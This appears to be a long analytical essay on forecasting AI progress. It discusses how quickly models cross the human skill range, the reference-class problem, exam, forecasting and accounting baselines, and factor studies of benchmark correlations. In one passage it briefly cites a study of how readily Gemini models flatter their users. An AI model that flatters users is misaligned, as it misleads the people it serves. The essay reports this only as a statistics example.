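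The last skill can be late in all three cases. Staggering is enough to make it late in the first two, and a single outlier is enough in the third. If 99 skills cross together and one (handling physical objects, say) crosses 30 years later, the average still goes from 10% to 90% in 2.9 years, but AI can't do a job that needs all 100 skills until three decades after the rest have crossed. The outlier doesn't fit the bell curve, so the square-root formula no longer applies exactly. The whole batch can also be late, since the width doesn't depend on $M$. So evidence that skills cross together isn't evidence that AI will soon do everything.

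Grace's second premise also depends on measuring general performance by an average. An employer who needs every part of a job done might instead measure it by the weakest skill. In the fast and staggered case, AI would lack at least one skill for decades. Then the last skill would go from 10% to 90% in 2.6 years, with all the others already near the top. On this measure, the stagger delays AI's entry into the human range but doesn't slow its crossing. Which measure is better depends on how far people can fill in for what AI still does badly.

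Skills can improve together and still cross the human range at different times. If two skills gain equally from each new model but one starts ten years of progress further below human beginners, it will cross ten years later, even though their scores rise in parallel. To estimate $s$ we therefore need the dates of crossings, which we can't get from a set of benchmark scores that all went up with the same release. The pace of investment matters too. If widths and midpoints are fixed distances in effective compute, doubling the OOMs developers add each year halves both $w$ and $s$, and the 12.8 becomes 6.4 without any change in how the skills relate to each other.

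The same averaging may happen within single tasks. Scott Alexander suggested on Slate Star Codex that self-driving cars were already much better than people at judging distances and reacting quickly, but much worse at coping with ice or with animals on the road. Such a car may be a mediocre driver on average without being mediocre at any particular skill. Its slow passage through the human range might then consist of quick crossings on sub-skills, years apart. Alexander still found it surprising that such averages fall within the human range so often. One reader replied that people only compare humans with computers where both have a plausible chance.

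Psychologists met this problem when they averaged the learning curves of many people or animals. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* describes how a group can appear to learn a rule gradually when each member discovers it suddenly, at a different moment. William Estes had warned in the 1950s that infinitely many sets of individual curves can produce the same average. Individuals needn't learn in a single jump, either. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, analysed 25,280 individual learning curves from four cognitive tasks and found that a model made of several connected pieces fitted them better than the single smooth curve familiar from averages. We therefore cannot tell from a smooth index of overall AI progress whether the separate skills crossed the human range slowly. The first two invented cases would look almost the same on such an index.

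### One case, many classes

Even with good measurements of $w$ and $s$ for past systems, a forecaster still has to choose which systems to base the forecast on. The insurer with the marathon-running smoker had the same difficulty, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Among the six historical crossings, the share that took more than 25 years depends heavily on the class chosen. It is three out of three for the board games, three out of six for all the tasks, one out of four for the tasks where a deep neural network completed the crossing, and zero out of two for the image tasks. A forecaster could place a future general system in any of these groups.

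Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that versions of this problem affect the main accounts of probability, including those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief as well as those that treat them as frequencies. His remedy is to take conditional probability as basic. A slow crossing then has no single probability, only a probability given that the system is a board-game program, or given that it uses a neural network, and these can differ without contradiction. Hájek conceded that this leaves the practical question open, since someone who has to act must still choose which condition to use.

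A statistical rule can make the choice of reference class more consistent. In 2009 the legal scholar Edward Cheng proposed that courts compare candidate classes using a standard criterion for choosing between statistical models, which favours models that fit the data and penalises complexity. A University of Kent blog discussed extending this approach to medicine. With six crossings, several of them related, there is little data for such a rule to use.

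### The outside view and its critics

The case for using a reference class at all comes mostly from psychology. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Daniel Kahneman recounts how, in the 1970s, he asked a team writing a school textbook how long it would need to finish. The guesses centred on two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert about similar teams. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had already known this but had still guessed about two years. The book took eight more years to finish.

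Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, distinguished an internal approach, which works from the details of the case, from an external one, which starts from how similar cases turned out. (The usual names today are the inside and the outside view.) They didn't recommend throwing the details away. A forecaster should make an intuitive estimate and then move it towards the class average, by an amount that depends on how well such estimates have predicted outcomes before:

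$$\text{forecast} = \text{class average} + \rho \times (\text{own estimate} - \text{class average}).$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. In their example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while similar books average 4,000. With a $\rho$ of 0.6, the corrected forecast is 8,800.

The formula shows why people argue over which reference class to use for takeoff. Nobody has a record of predicting takeoffs, so $\rho$ ought to be low. With an invented value of 0.2 and a forecaster whose own estimate is two years, the forecast is 24.4 years if the class averages 30 years and 2.8 years if it averages three. The forecast depends nearly entirely on the choice of class, which nobody can check against earlier takeoffs.

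Kahneman and Tversky saw part of this difficulty. They wrote that many prediction problems are essentially unique, with little relevant past data, such as predicting when someone would find a cure for leukaemia. They also noted that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure. It has since spread to project planning, where past cases are plentiful. According to *From Nobel Prize to project management*, the American Planning Association encouraged planners in 2005 to use reference classes alongside their ordinary methods.

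Yudkowsky thinks the outside view cannot forecast general AI. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) told the economist Robin Hanson that an outside view needs cases that are close to independent draws from one distribution, and that people tend to choose analogies after deciding on the answer. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky later called the resulting game "reference class tennis". One commenter had put self-improving AI in the same class as prophecies of a new world, which had allegedly never come true. Hanson had grouped it with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and extrapolated to an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky could have grouped it with the origin of life. Whatever happened, one of the three could say afterwards that self-improving AI had obviously belonged in their class.

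Hanson replied that he had offered far more than this one projection, and that inside and outside views lie on a continuum. He would rather both sides state the abstractions they rely on and check how those abstractions had performed before. The causal reasoning Yudkowsky prefers needs the same check, because "self-improving" is also an abstraction and has even less of a track record.

In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo objected that people used the term for extrapolated trends, deference to experts and the feeling that an idea sounds like science fiction, and guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class at all. The shared label gives these other methods credibility that reference classes earned elsewhere. A proper reference class needs a larger sample and closer similarities than an analogy does. By that standard, "general AI will be like chess" is an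 analogy until someone shows that chess represents a sizeable set of relevantly similar cases. One reviewer thought a permanent ban on the term went too far and would only ask people to say which method they mean.

### Tests for a good class

A usable reference class should share a causal mechanism with the new case. Students who regularly finish their homework a day before the deadline will probably do so again, because the same habits are at work each time. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky's test is whether the new case differs from the old ones no more than they differ from each other. Chess programs of the 1980s and 1990s resembled each other closely, since they searched through moves and improved with faster hardware. A network that learns from broad text improves in a different way, so anyone who uses the time those programs took to cross the human range to predict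 its progress needs to explain why the comparison still holds.

The class also needs enough independent cases, and requiring a shared mechanism leaves fewer of them. Kahneman and Tversky described this trade-off for books. The class of all novels is large but mixed, while the class of novels by the same author is a closer match but small. The historical record already amounts to nearer two independent histories than six. A forecaster can partly get around the trade-off by using several classes at once. Kahneman suggested this in an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), crediting the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg. He said that if the classes give similar forecasts, the result is probably about right, and if they don't, the forecaster has more thinking to do. The classes give different forecasts for general AI, so it falls under the second case.

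Finally, the forecaster should choose the reference class before seeing the results. Grace does fairly well here because she published in January 2015, before there were foundation models, although she did know how long chess had taken. Anyone who draws up a class of foundation models now has already seen many of their scores and can include or leave out tasks accordingly. Forecasters can avoid this problem by writing down the tasks, the human levels and the rule for admitting a system in advance, and counting only the crossings that come afterwards.

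## When general models passed human baselines

The best-known early comparisons between foundation models and people used exams. On March 14, 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 with its scores on tests written for people. Its score on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, drew the most attention. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* puts GPT-4 at the 90th percentile and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, at the 10th. On those figures, general models went from scoring below most test takers to scoring above most of them in one generation.

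GPT-4 did not improve as much on any other exam. It gained 40 percentile points on the US law school entrance test and 36 on the verbal section of the GRE, the graduate school entrance test. On the GRE's writing section it gained nothing and stayed at about the 54th percentile, and on the Advanced Placement exam in English literature it scored between the 8th and 22nd. Half the marks in the bar exam are for written answers, so the 90th percentile looked odd beside these results. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) investigated the source of that figure.

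### One score, several percentiles

The body that writes the bar exam doesn't publish percentiles. GPT-4's reported 90th percentile is consistent with unofficial conversions based on the February exam in Illinois. Most February candidates have already failed the July exam. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 Illinois candidates were retaking it. GPT-4's score of 298 out of 400 therefore ranks much higher among February candidates than among July candidates, where it would be at about the 68th percentile.

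Martínez also estimated how GPT-4 compares with people taking the exam for the first time, and with those who pass. First-timers average 287.6 points. Assuming a bell curve, and taking its spread from New York's pass rate, about 62% of first-timers score below GPT-4 and about 31% score below 270, the usual pass mark. GPT-4's percentile among those who pass is therefore about

$$\frac{62 - 31}{100 - 31} \approx 45\%.$$

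(The paper's tables also give 45, but its abstract gives 48.) On the written half alone, GPT-4 scored at about the 15th percentile among those who passed.

In March 2023, a general model scored 298 points, above the median first-time candidate but slightly below the median candidate who passed. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who first tested GPT-4 reject the lower percentile.

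The 298 is uncertain. The lawyers who marked GPT-4's essays had no official marking scheme and reported no training as bar examiners. They compared the essays with sample "good" answers from Maryland, but nobody had published the marks those answers received. The multiple-choice score is more reliable, since Martínez got almost exactly the same result in 50 new runs, but it depends on the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9% right (the 64th percentile of first-time test-takers) with a bare instruction to answer the question, and 79.5% (the 87th percentile) with worked examples and clearer formatting.

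GPT-4 outscores GPT-3.5 under all of these choices. Among first-time test-takers, GPT-3.5 placed at about the 2nd percentile and GPT-4 at about the 62nd, a gain of roughly 2.4 standard deviations. The exam is therefore good evidence that the models improved quickly, but it doesn't reliably show which human level GPT-4 had reached.

### People on a scale built for models

A single exam can't show when models passed human baselines in general technical ability. The most direct attempt to establish this is the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* (2026). It builds on a method that researchers at Google DeepMind and the research group Epoch AI described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Epoch AI also uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

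The method gives each model a capability $C$ and each benchmark, meaning a standard test for AI, a difficulty $D$. A computer picks the values that best reproduce the scores models actually got, on the assumption that

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}},$$

where $a$ is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half the marks. Since many models have taken several benchmarks, the fit can rank two models that never took the same one.

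The Policy Lab entered groups of people into this database as if each group were a model. It took human scores from published papers and sorted them into levels. "Average humans" are mostly crowd workers, who are paid small sums for online tasks. "Skilled generalists" have an advanced education in a field other than the one being tested, "domain experts" are PhD-level specialists or expert professionals, and "top performers" are people such as Olympiad medallists. Committees of experts are a separate level.

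It then removed eight of the 38 benchmarks, including the puzzle test ARC-AGI and several tests of common sense. Most of the eight are easy for people and were long hard for AI, which conflicts with the method's assumption that every test lies on one scale of difficulty. The remaining benchmarks are mainly technical and scientific, and they gave these results:

| Group | Estimated capability | Human scores used | Date the models' trend reaches it |
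| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average humans | 0.55 | 3 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | 4 | February 2024 |
| Domain experts | 2.54 | 3 | May 2025 |
| Committees of domain experts | 2.97 | 2 | not given |
| Top performers | 4.53 | 2 | October 2027 (projected) |

The dates come from a straight line through the three best models at each point in time, so they can differ slightly from when an actual model first reached each baseline. For instance, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matches the domain experts' capability and came out in March 2025, two months before the line reaches that level. The strongest model in the data, GPT-5, has a capability of 2.81.

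Models took 29 months to get from the level of average humans to that of domain experts. The distance from domain experts to top performers is also 1.99 units, so the projection depends on the same pace continuing for another 29 months. Epoch AI's own index, which uses a different scale, rose by about 1.25 points a month between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, and continued at almost the same rate until GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026.

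There is much less data on humans than on models. The top-performer level is based on two scores: 90% on a set of hard competition problems, by a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the best player's 90% on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken. The Policy Lab gives a 95% interval of May 2027 to March 2028 for the last crossing, but this leaves out uncertainty about the top-performer level. If that level is off by half a unit in either direction, the date moves by about seven months.

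Some of the other entries are poor measurements of human performance. The score for skilled generalists on the competition problems comes from a single computer science PhD student. The experts' 89.8% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, is an estimate from the paper that introduced the test. One of the two committee scores is the rate at which finance experts agreed with each other. One of the three scores for average humans comes from TriviaQA, which is also on the list of removed benchmarks.

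When the Policy Lab kept all the benchmarks, average humans ranked above both skilled generalists and domain experts. Crowd workers had mostly taken tests of common sense, which count as hard on this scale because models used to fail them. Experts had mostly taken science tests and got no credit for common sense. The Policy Lab tried to fill the gaps by assuming that generalists and experts would score 100% wherever average people scored above 90%. This moved most of the expert groups back above the average humans, but the average humans still looked more capable than they should.

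The Policy Lab attributes the remaining anomaly to missing data, since nobody had given the hard tests to ordinary people. That is probably part of the explanation, but a single number also cannot represent people who beat the models on puzzles and lose to them on chemistry, which is why *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the one scale with four. "December 2022" is therefore the date when models matched ordinary people on technical and scientific questions, and the date would differ for other kinds of test. Models have since caught up on at least one of the removed tests, the first version of ARC-AGI. Crowd workers scored 77% on it and a human panel scored 98%, while ARC Prize, which runs the test, lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5% in November 2026.

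One reader objected that models can't have passed average people and experts, because both are still employable. The Policy Lab answered that real experts had taken these tests, with limited time, and had scored lower than the leading models. Both points are valid, because the models outscored people on the tests, but those results don't establish whether models would also outperform people in jobs.

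### Forecasting

Forecasting contests avoid a weakness of exams, because a model can't have seen the answers in training if the events haven't happened yet. The forecasting website Metaculus has run such contests since 2024. Bots built on language models face ten professionals, whom Metaculus picks for their record on the site. On each question, the score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

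$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{professionals}}}\right).$$

Suppose the bots gave an event a 60% chance and the professionals 75%. If it happens, the bots score −22. Zero is a tie.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots trailed the professionals by 11.3 points per question in the third quarter of 2024, 8.9 in the fourth, and 17.7 and 20.0 in the first two quarters of 2025. The gap was 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer. In mid-2025, the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. A year later, the difference was 0.3%.

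The gap seems to have grown before it closed, but the growth may be chance. The professionals answer only about a hundred questions a round, so the 95% intervals are wide, and those for the first round (−21.8 to −0.7) and mid-2025 (−28.6 to −11.4) overlap. The later change is too large to dismiss as chance, since the interval for spring 2026 (−4.9 to 2.4) lies entirely above the one for mid-2025.

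Although the teams tied, four of the ten professionals still did better than every bot in summer 2026, down from nine in spring. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* also explains that the professionals had three days per question and could read each other's forecasts, while the bots answered in the last hour and a half. Metaculus had to change the format of some numerical questions because bot makers had found a way to gain points by putting all their probability on whole numbers, which people entering forecasts by hand couldn't easily do.

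Most of these bots also have a *scaffold*, which is software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or a fixed procedure. In spring 2026, the best bot that used Metaculus' plain standard prompt came 18th of 173. Metaculus' model leaderboard uses a fixed prompt, according to *FutureEval* (2026), whereas its tournaments are open to anything a developer can build. This may explain why Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* found AI still far from the professionals on a Metaculus chart of model scores in May 2026. If the chart shows that leaderboard, AI had roughly matched the professionals with scaffolds but not yet without them.

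The comparison group matters as much in forecasting as it did in the bar exam. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a plain-prompt bot came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, in the top 3%. It also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered most of the questions, in the bottom half of that group.

None of the Metaculus rounds includes ordinary people as a low human level, so they don't give a traversal time. ForecastBench, another contest, does compare models with the public. By October 2025, GPT-4.5 and other models were ahead of the median member of the public but behind superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the gap had probably closed. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de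 Neufville, 2026) explains that "parity" means the two were statistically indistinguishable. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so the traversal took at least 17 months, and longer if an earlier model had already passed the public.

De Neufville wrote a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but now thinks they are close. De Neufville works with a company that makes forecasting bots, but the change of mind fits the tournament results.

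### Accounting

Mercor, a company that sells expert-written tests and data to AI developers, hired 12 licensed accountants to study how much AI would help them. Each had four realistic tasks in closing a company's books at the end of a month, which meant finding the right numbers in its files, doing the sums and delivering a table. The models then got perfect scores on their own, so a human partner could add nothing. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) therefore compares unaided people with unaided models.

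The accountants averaged 37%, with individual attempts ranging from 0% to about 90%, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts, each in under ten minutes. Mercor also ran older models on the same tasks, which shows when models overtook the accountants. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored close to zero. OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants' average in spring 2025, and GPT-5 reached about 69% that August.

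Barton says the best models now beat the best accountant in the study. Claude Opus 5 came out in July 2026, so models took at most 15 months to go from the average of the twelve accountants to the best of them. This is only part of the human range. The twelve had five and a half years of experience on average, so none was a beginner, and there's no reason to think the best of them was among the best accountants in the world.

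The low human scores also reflect the design of the tasks. They were originally written to make models fail, with hidden requirements that built on each other, so one missed number could make the whole answer wrong. A junior accountant was expected to score 30% and a mid-level one 55%. This kind of scoring makes progress look abrupt. If a task has 20 steps and every step must be right, someone who gets each step right 90% of the time will complete 12% of such tasks. At 95% per step, that rises to 36%, and at 99%, to 82%. A model could therefore go from well below these accountants to well above them with a modest rise in reliability.

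Classifying transactions, another accounting task, seems to have a different history. Digits, which sells accounting software, had general models, accountants and its own specialised product classify 2,000 transactions. Five general models beat the accountants, which had not happened in its earlier tests, but the best general model was still 17 percentage points behind the specialised product. Digits clearly benefits from reporting that its own product did best, but has less to gain from reporting that general models beat people.

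### Months and decades

These traversal times are far shorter than the 49 years for chess or the 30 or more for Go:

| Test | Low human level | High human level | Traversal time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical benchmarks | Crowd workers | Domain experts | 29 months |
| Technical benchmarks | Crowd workers | Top performers | 58 months (projected) |
| ForecastBench | Median member of the public | Superforecasters | 17 months or more |
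| Month-end accounting | Average of 12 accountants | Best of the 12 | 15 months or less |

Much of the difference in crossing times remains after allowing for the endpoints. The projected 58 months cover roughly the full human range, which took chess programs ten times as long. In the upper part of the range, chess programs took 26 years to go from strong club level to the top, compared with a projected 29 months from domain expert to top performer. But the new figures are close to the fastest earlier ones. AI crossed the range on ImageNet in three years, or eight by the stricter count, and Go programs went from keen amateur to world champion in five to seven. Like foundation models, the systems that made those crossings were deep neural networks, but they were specialised. So the short times for foundation models don't by themselves show that generality caused the speedup.

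Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes similar results in several areas, with the best models reaching or passing the human baseline in image classification, language understanding and broad academic knowledge. In the past year, they also reached or approached it in PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics. They were still below it at operating a computer through its graphical interface, but their success rate on the OSWorld test had risen from about 12% to 66.3%, within six percentage points of the human rate. The gap was wider for reading analogue clocks, which the best model did correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people.

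However, the "human baseline" is a different group in nearly every case. On OSWorld it is computer science students who didn't know the software. On MMLU, crowd workers scored 34.5% and the estimate for experts is 89.8%, so the date of a crossing could differ by years depending on which group is used. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei et al., 2025) checked 115 human baselines against a list of good practices and found shortcomings in how researchers had obtained them. The Policy Lab lists some common problems, including samples that range from a handful of experts to thousands of crowd workers, and differences in pay, time limits and access to tools.

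Poor baselines make a single crossing look earlier, since tired or badly paid people are easier to beat, but they don't always make AI look quicker to cross the human range. Traversal time depends on the distance between two groups, and a flawed test can stretch that distance. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, skilled non-experts scored 21.9%, which is worse than guessing among the four options. Its makers had deliberately kept questions that their experts could answer and most non-experts couldn't, which exaggerates the gap between the groups. When OpenAI recruited its own experts, they scored 69.7%, well below the original experts' 81.2%.

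Contamination, when test questions end up in a model's training data, can also make a crossing happen earlier. The AI Index mentions accusations, which Meta disputed, that the company trained Llama 4 on test questions. Old public tests are the most vulnerable to contamination, and forecasting questions are barely affected. Models also improved rapidly at forecasting, so contamination is unlikely to explain most of the pattern.

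A harder problem is that nearly all of these tests have definite answers and leave out much of the job. Chess has definite answers too, but winning games is all there is to playing chess well, whereas a lawyer's work includes much that the bar exam doesn't test. Barton notes that the accounting tasks left out talking to clients, asking colleagues for help and knowing the company, and that the skills they did test were the ones models are best at. Crossing the human range on accounting tasks is therefore a different kind of event from crossing it in chess, and is weaker evidence of when AI could do the work.

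The timing of the tests also matters. Chess players had ratings long before any program could beat the champion, so people could follow programs up the whole scale. Developers of AI benchmarks usually make them slightly too hard for current models. The AI Index observes that models master within months tests that were meant to last for years. Barton adds that some tasks now take teams of experts tens of hours to build, so a single person couldn't complete them without similar time and help. On a test like that, the human baseline is low, and models are already close to it when testing begins.

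Running old models on new tests, as Mercor did with GPT-4o, fills gaps in the models' history, but gaps in the human data are harder to fill. Mercor tested no trainees and no leading accountants, and the Policy Lab had no scores from ordinary people on the hardest benchmarks. Until someone gives the same test to beginners, typical practitioners and the best in the field, most traversal times for general models will cover only part of the human range, usually the part that was convenient to measure.

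## Whether one model's crossings count as separate evidence

Google released Gemini 3 with a table of nineteen varied benchmarks on which it had the best score so far, according to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. If a later model passed people on twenty tests at once, someone building a reference class could count this as twenty fast crossings, or as one, because all twenty came from one company training one good model.

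Whether one model's crossings count as one case or many can decide the forecast. The six older traversal times average about 27 years, counting retinopathy as 20 years. If the new model's crossings took two years each (an invented figure), adding them as twenty cases would lower the average to 7.7 years, while adding them as one case would lower it only to 23.

### Why the crossings are connected

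A single set of weights produces all twenty scores. If the company found cleaner training text or bought more chips, most of the scores probably rose together, and a botched training run would have lowered most of them together.

The tests also overlap. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) compared 591 models on twelve tests. Scores on high-school European and US history correlated at 0.97, and three collections of questions on subjects such as law, health and marketing correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99. Once a model has passed people on one of these tests, passing them on another adds little evidence.

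Models from different companies are connected too. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that developers train on overlapping internet text, design each model to improve on earlier ones, and aim at the same published benchmarks. Some also train new models on text that older models wrote.

Release dates can make crossings look connected when the skills are unrelated. If a company releases a model every six months, and its AI passes the human level in twenty skills at unrelated times spread evenly over three years, each of the six releases will bring three or four crossings. Release dates also make traversal times less precise. If one release is the first past the low human level in a skill and the next is the first past the high one, the traversal may have taken anything from a few days to almost a year. Pooling several companies' releases shortens the gaps between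 dates but doesn't eliminate them.

### How many observations twenty tests are worth

Statisticians express this kind of dependence as an *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as a set of correlated ones. Suppose we average $n$ traversal times, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair has correlation $r$. The variance of the average is

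$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr).$$

Independent observations would give $\sigma^2$ divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}.$$

For twenty tests, the answer falls quickly as $r$ rises:

| Correlation $r$ | Effective sample size of 20 tests | Limit with any number of tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | none |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
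| 0.56 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The limit is $1/r$, so at a correlation of 0.56 a thousand tests would still be worth less than two.

Even a low correlation between observations can greatly reduce the effective sample size when many of them share a source. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of how readily Google's Gemini models flatter their users, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of only 0.171, but each prompt had about 25 responses, so the effective sample size was about 1,716.

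The values 0.56 and 0.8 in the table are close to what researchers have found for language models' scores. It is doubtful that they are the right values to use here, because of how those researchers got them.

### What the factor studies found

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed a single general ability behind them all. Researchers now apply the same methods to language models. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescale the columns so that every test counts equally.

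*Principal component analysis* then finds the weighted sum of test scores that spreads the models out the most. This is the first component. The second component is the weighted sum that captures most of what the first leaves over, and so on. With two tests, the first component accounts for $(1+r)/2$ of the variation, which is 90% if $r$ is 0.8 but still 50% if the tests are unrelated. So the percentage means little without the number of tests. If all $n$ tests have the same correlation with each other, the share of the first component is

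$$\frac{1 + (n-1)r}{n} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{eff}}}.$$

A first component of 80% and an effective sample size of 1.25 are then the same finding in different units.

*Factor analysis* is a related method that analyzes the variation tests share and sets aside what is specific to each test. A test's *loading* on a factor measures how closely its scores follow that factor. With a single factor, the loading is a correlation, and its square is the share of the test's variation that the factor accounts for. A *general factor* is one on which all the tests have sizeable positive loadings. In Ilić and Gignac's data, a set of mathematics questions had the highest loading on the general factor, 0.96, so the factor accounted for about 92% of the variation in models' scores on those questions.

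Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found no single dominant factor in the scores of 29 models. Three factors fitted best, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling (predicting text). However, the fit was poor by the usual standards, and 17 of the models were versions from just two companies, OpenAI and Cohere. Ilić and Gignac did find a general factor, and it was stronger than the one in people. The average correlation between models' scores on different tests was 0.73, while the figure for people is typically 0.45 to 0.50. Part of the difference comes from the models' tests being longer and therefore more precise. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*,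 used only pretrained models that had not yet been fine-tuned to follow instructions, and one component still accounted for nearly 80% of the variation.

Later studies used more models or newer ones. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed thousands of public models on puzzles and reasoning tasks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) took scores from a leaderboard run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Zhu used the leaderboard as it stood on July 6, 2026.

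| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | Three factors, together 82% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | General factor, 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | not given | First component, nearly 80% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 | Largest of five factors, 72% of shared variation |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | not given | One factor, 75% |
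| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 0.82 | First component, 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 0.79 | First component, 79.4% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because some are shares of all the variation and others are shares of only the variation the tests have in common. The seven studies are also less independent than they look in the table. Ruan, Kearns, and Ilić and Gignac all used the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face, and two of the 2026 studies both used the Artificial Analysis leaderboard.

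Critics have pointed to the disagreement about the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one study's three factors and another's single factor as a sign that the methods don't yet suit AI. The number does depend heavily on the rule for when to stop extracting factors, and Zhu mentions a study that found eight. But the exact number matters less here than it would for a theory of machine intelligence. Burnell's three factors also correlate positively with each other, and even the average correlation of 0.56 is enough to make twenty tests equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

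### What pooling old and new models does

A table of language models usually mixes small models with large ones and old models with new ones, and this mix could produce a general factor. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary would correlate strongly in a school with pupils from five to sixteen, because older children have bigger feet and larger vocabularies, but most of the correlation would disappear within one class. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks and warned about this problem. One of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

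When Kearns controlled for models' number of parameters, the average correlation between their scores fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns concluded that the dominant factor mostly reflected size, and built a statistical model that included size, in which the largest factor accounted for only 41% of the shared variation. But the largest factor also accounted for 41% in a version that left out size and only allowed for the S-shaped relation between ability and test scores. So the first factor's dominance seems to come at least partly from fitting straight lines to curved data.

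Krakauer and Zhu removed the effect of release date instead. In Krakauer's 19 models, the first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, the first factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty range includes no fall. Both studies still found a general factor, and no other factor was stronger than chance would produce.

Whether to remove the trend depends on the question. A buyer choosing between two models released this month would want to remove it. For someone asking whether skills rise together over the years, the trend is relevant but weak evidence. If a table listed the yearly scores of the best chess, draughts and Go programs from 1970 to 2000, the three columns would probably correlate strongly because all three kinds of program improved, even though they had no weights in common. A shared trend therefore can't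 distinguish foundation models from a collection of specialised systems.

A model that is unusually good at mathematics for its date also tends to be unusually good at programming. This correlation, which remains after removing the effect of date, is harder to get from separate systems. Size should be treated differently from date, because removing its effect discards part of what would make foundation models a class of their own. A larger language model tends to do better at most things, whereas a larger chess program doesn't play better Go.

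Krakauer also argues that the general factor has begun to break up. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onward, when companies began to train models to reason at length before answering. This evidence is thin because four models can produce at most three components, so even unrelated scores would put well over a third of the variation in the first. When Krakauer added the models to a single pool one at a time, the first component's share stayed above 90%.

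Another argument in the same paper needs correcting. After removing the first component from five tests, Krakauer found that the correlations between the remaining scores were mostly negative, averaging −0.24, and took this as a sign of specialised abilities that the general factor hides. But the first component was close to a plain average of the five tests. Removing it makes each model's remaining scores sum to roughly zero, and with five tests that alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The negative average is therefore not evidence of specialised abilities, though the pattern of which tests stayed positively correlated may still mean something (grade-school arithmetic went with programming, and competition mathematics with graduate-level science).

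### "Claudiness"

Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the data behind its capabilities index, using benchmarks from 2023 onward. The first component captured about half the variation, less than in the other studies. The second was borderline, barely larger than one would expect from random data of the same shape. Models scored high on it if they were good at long computer tasks but poor at vision and, oddly, at the hardest mathematics.

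The analyst was puzzled by this combination until a colleague said, "it's Claude". The five models highest on the component were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

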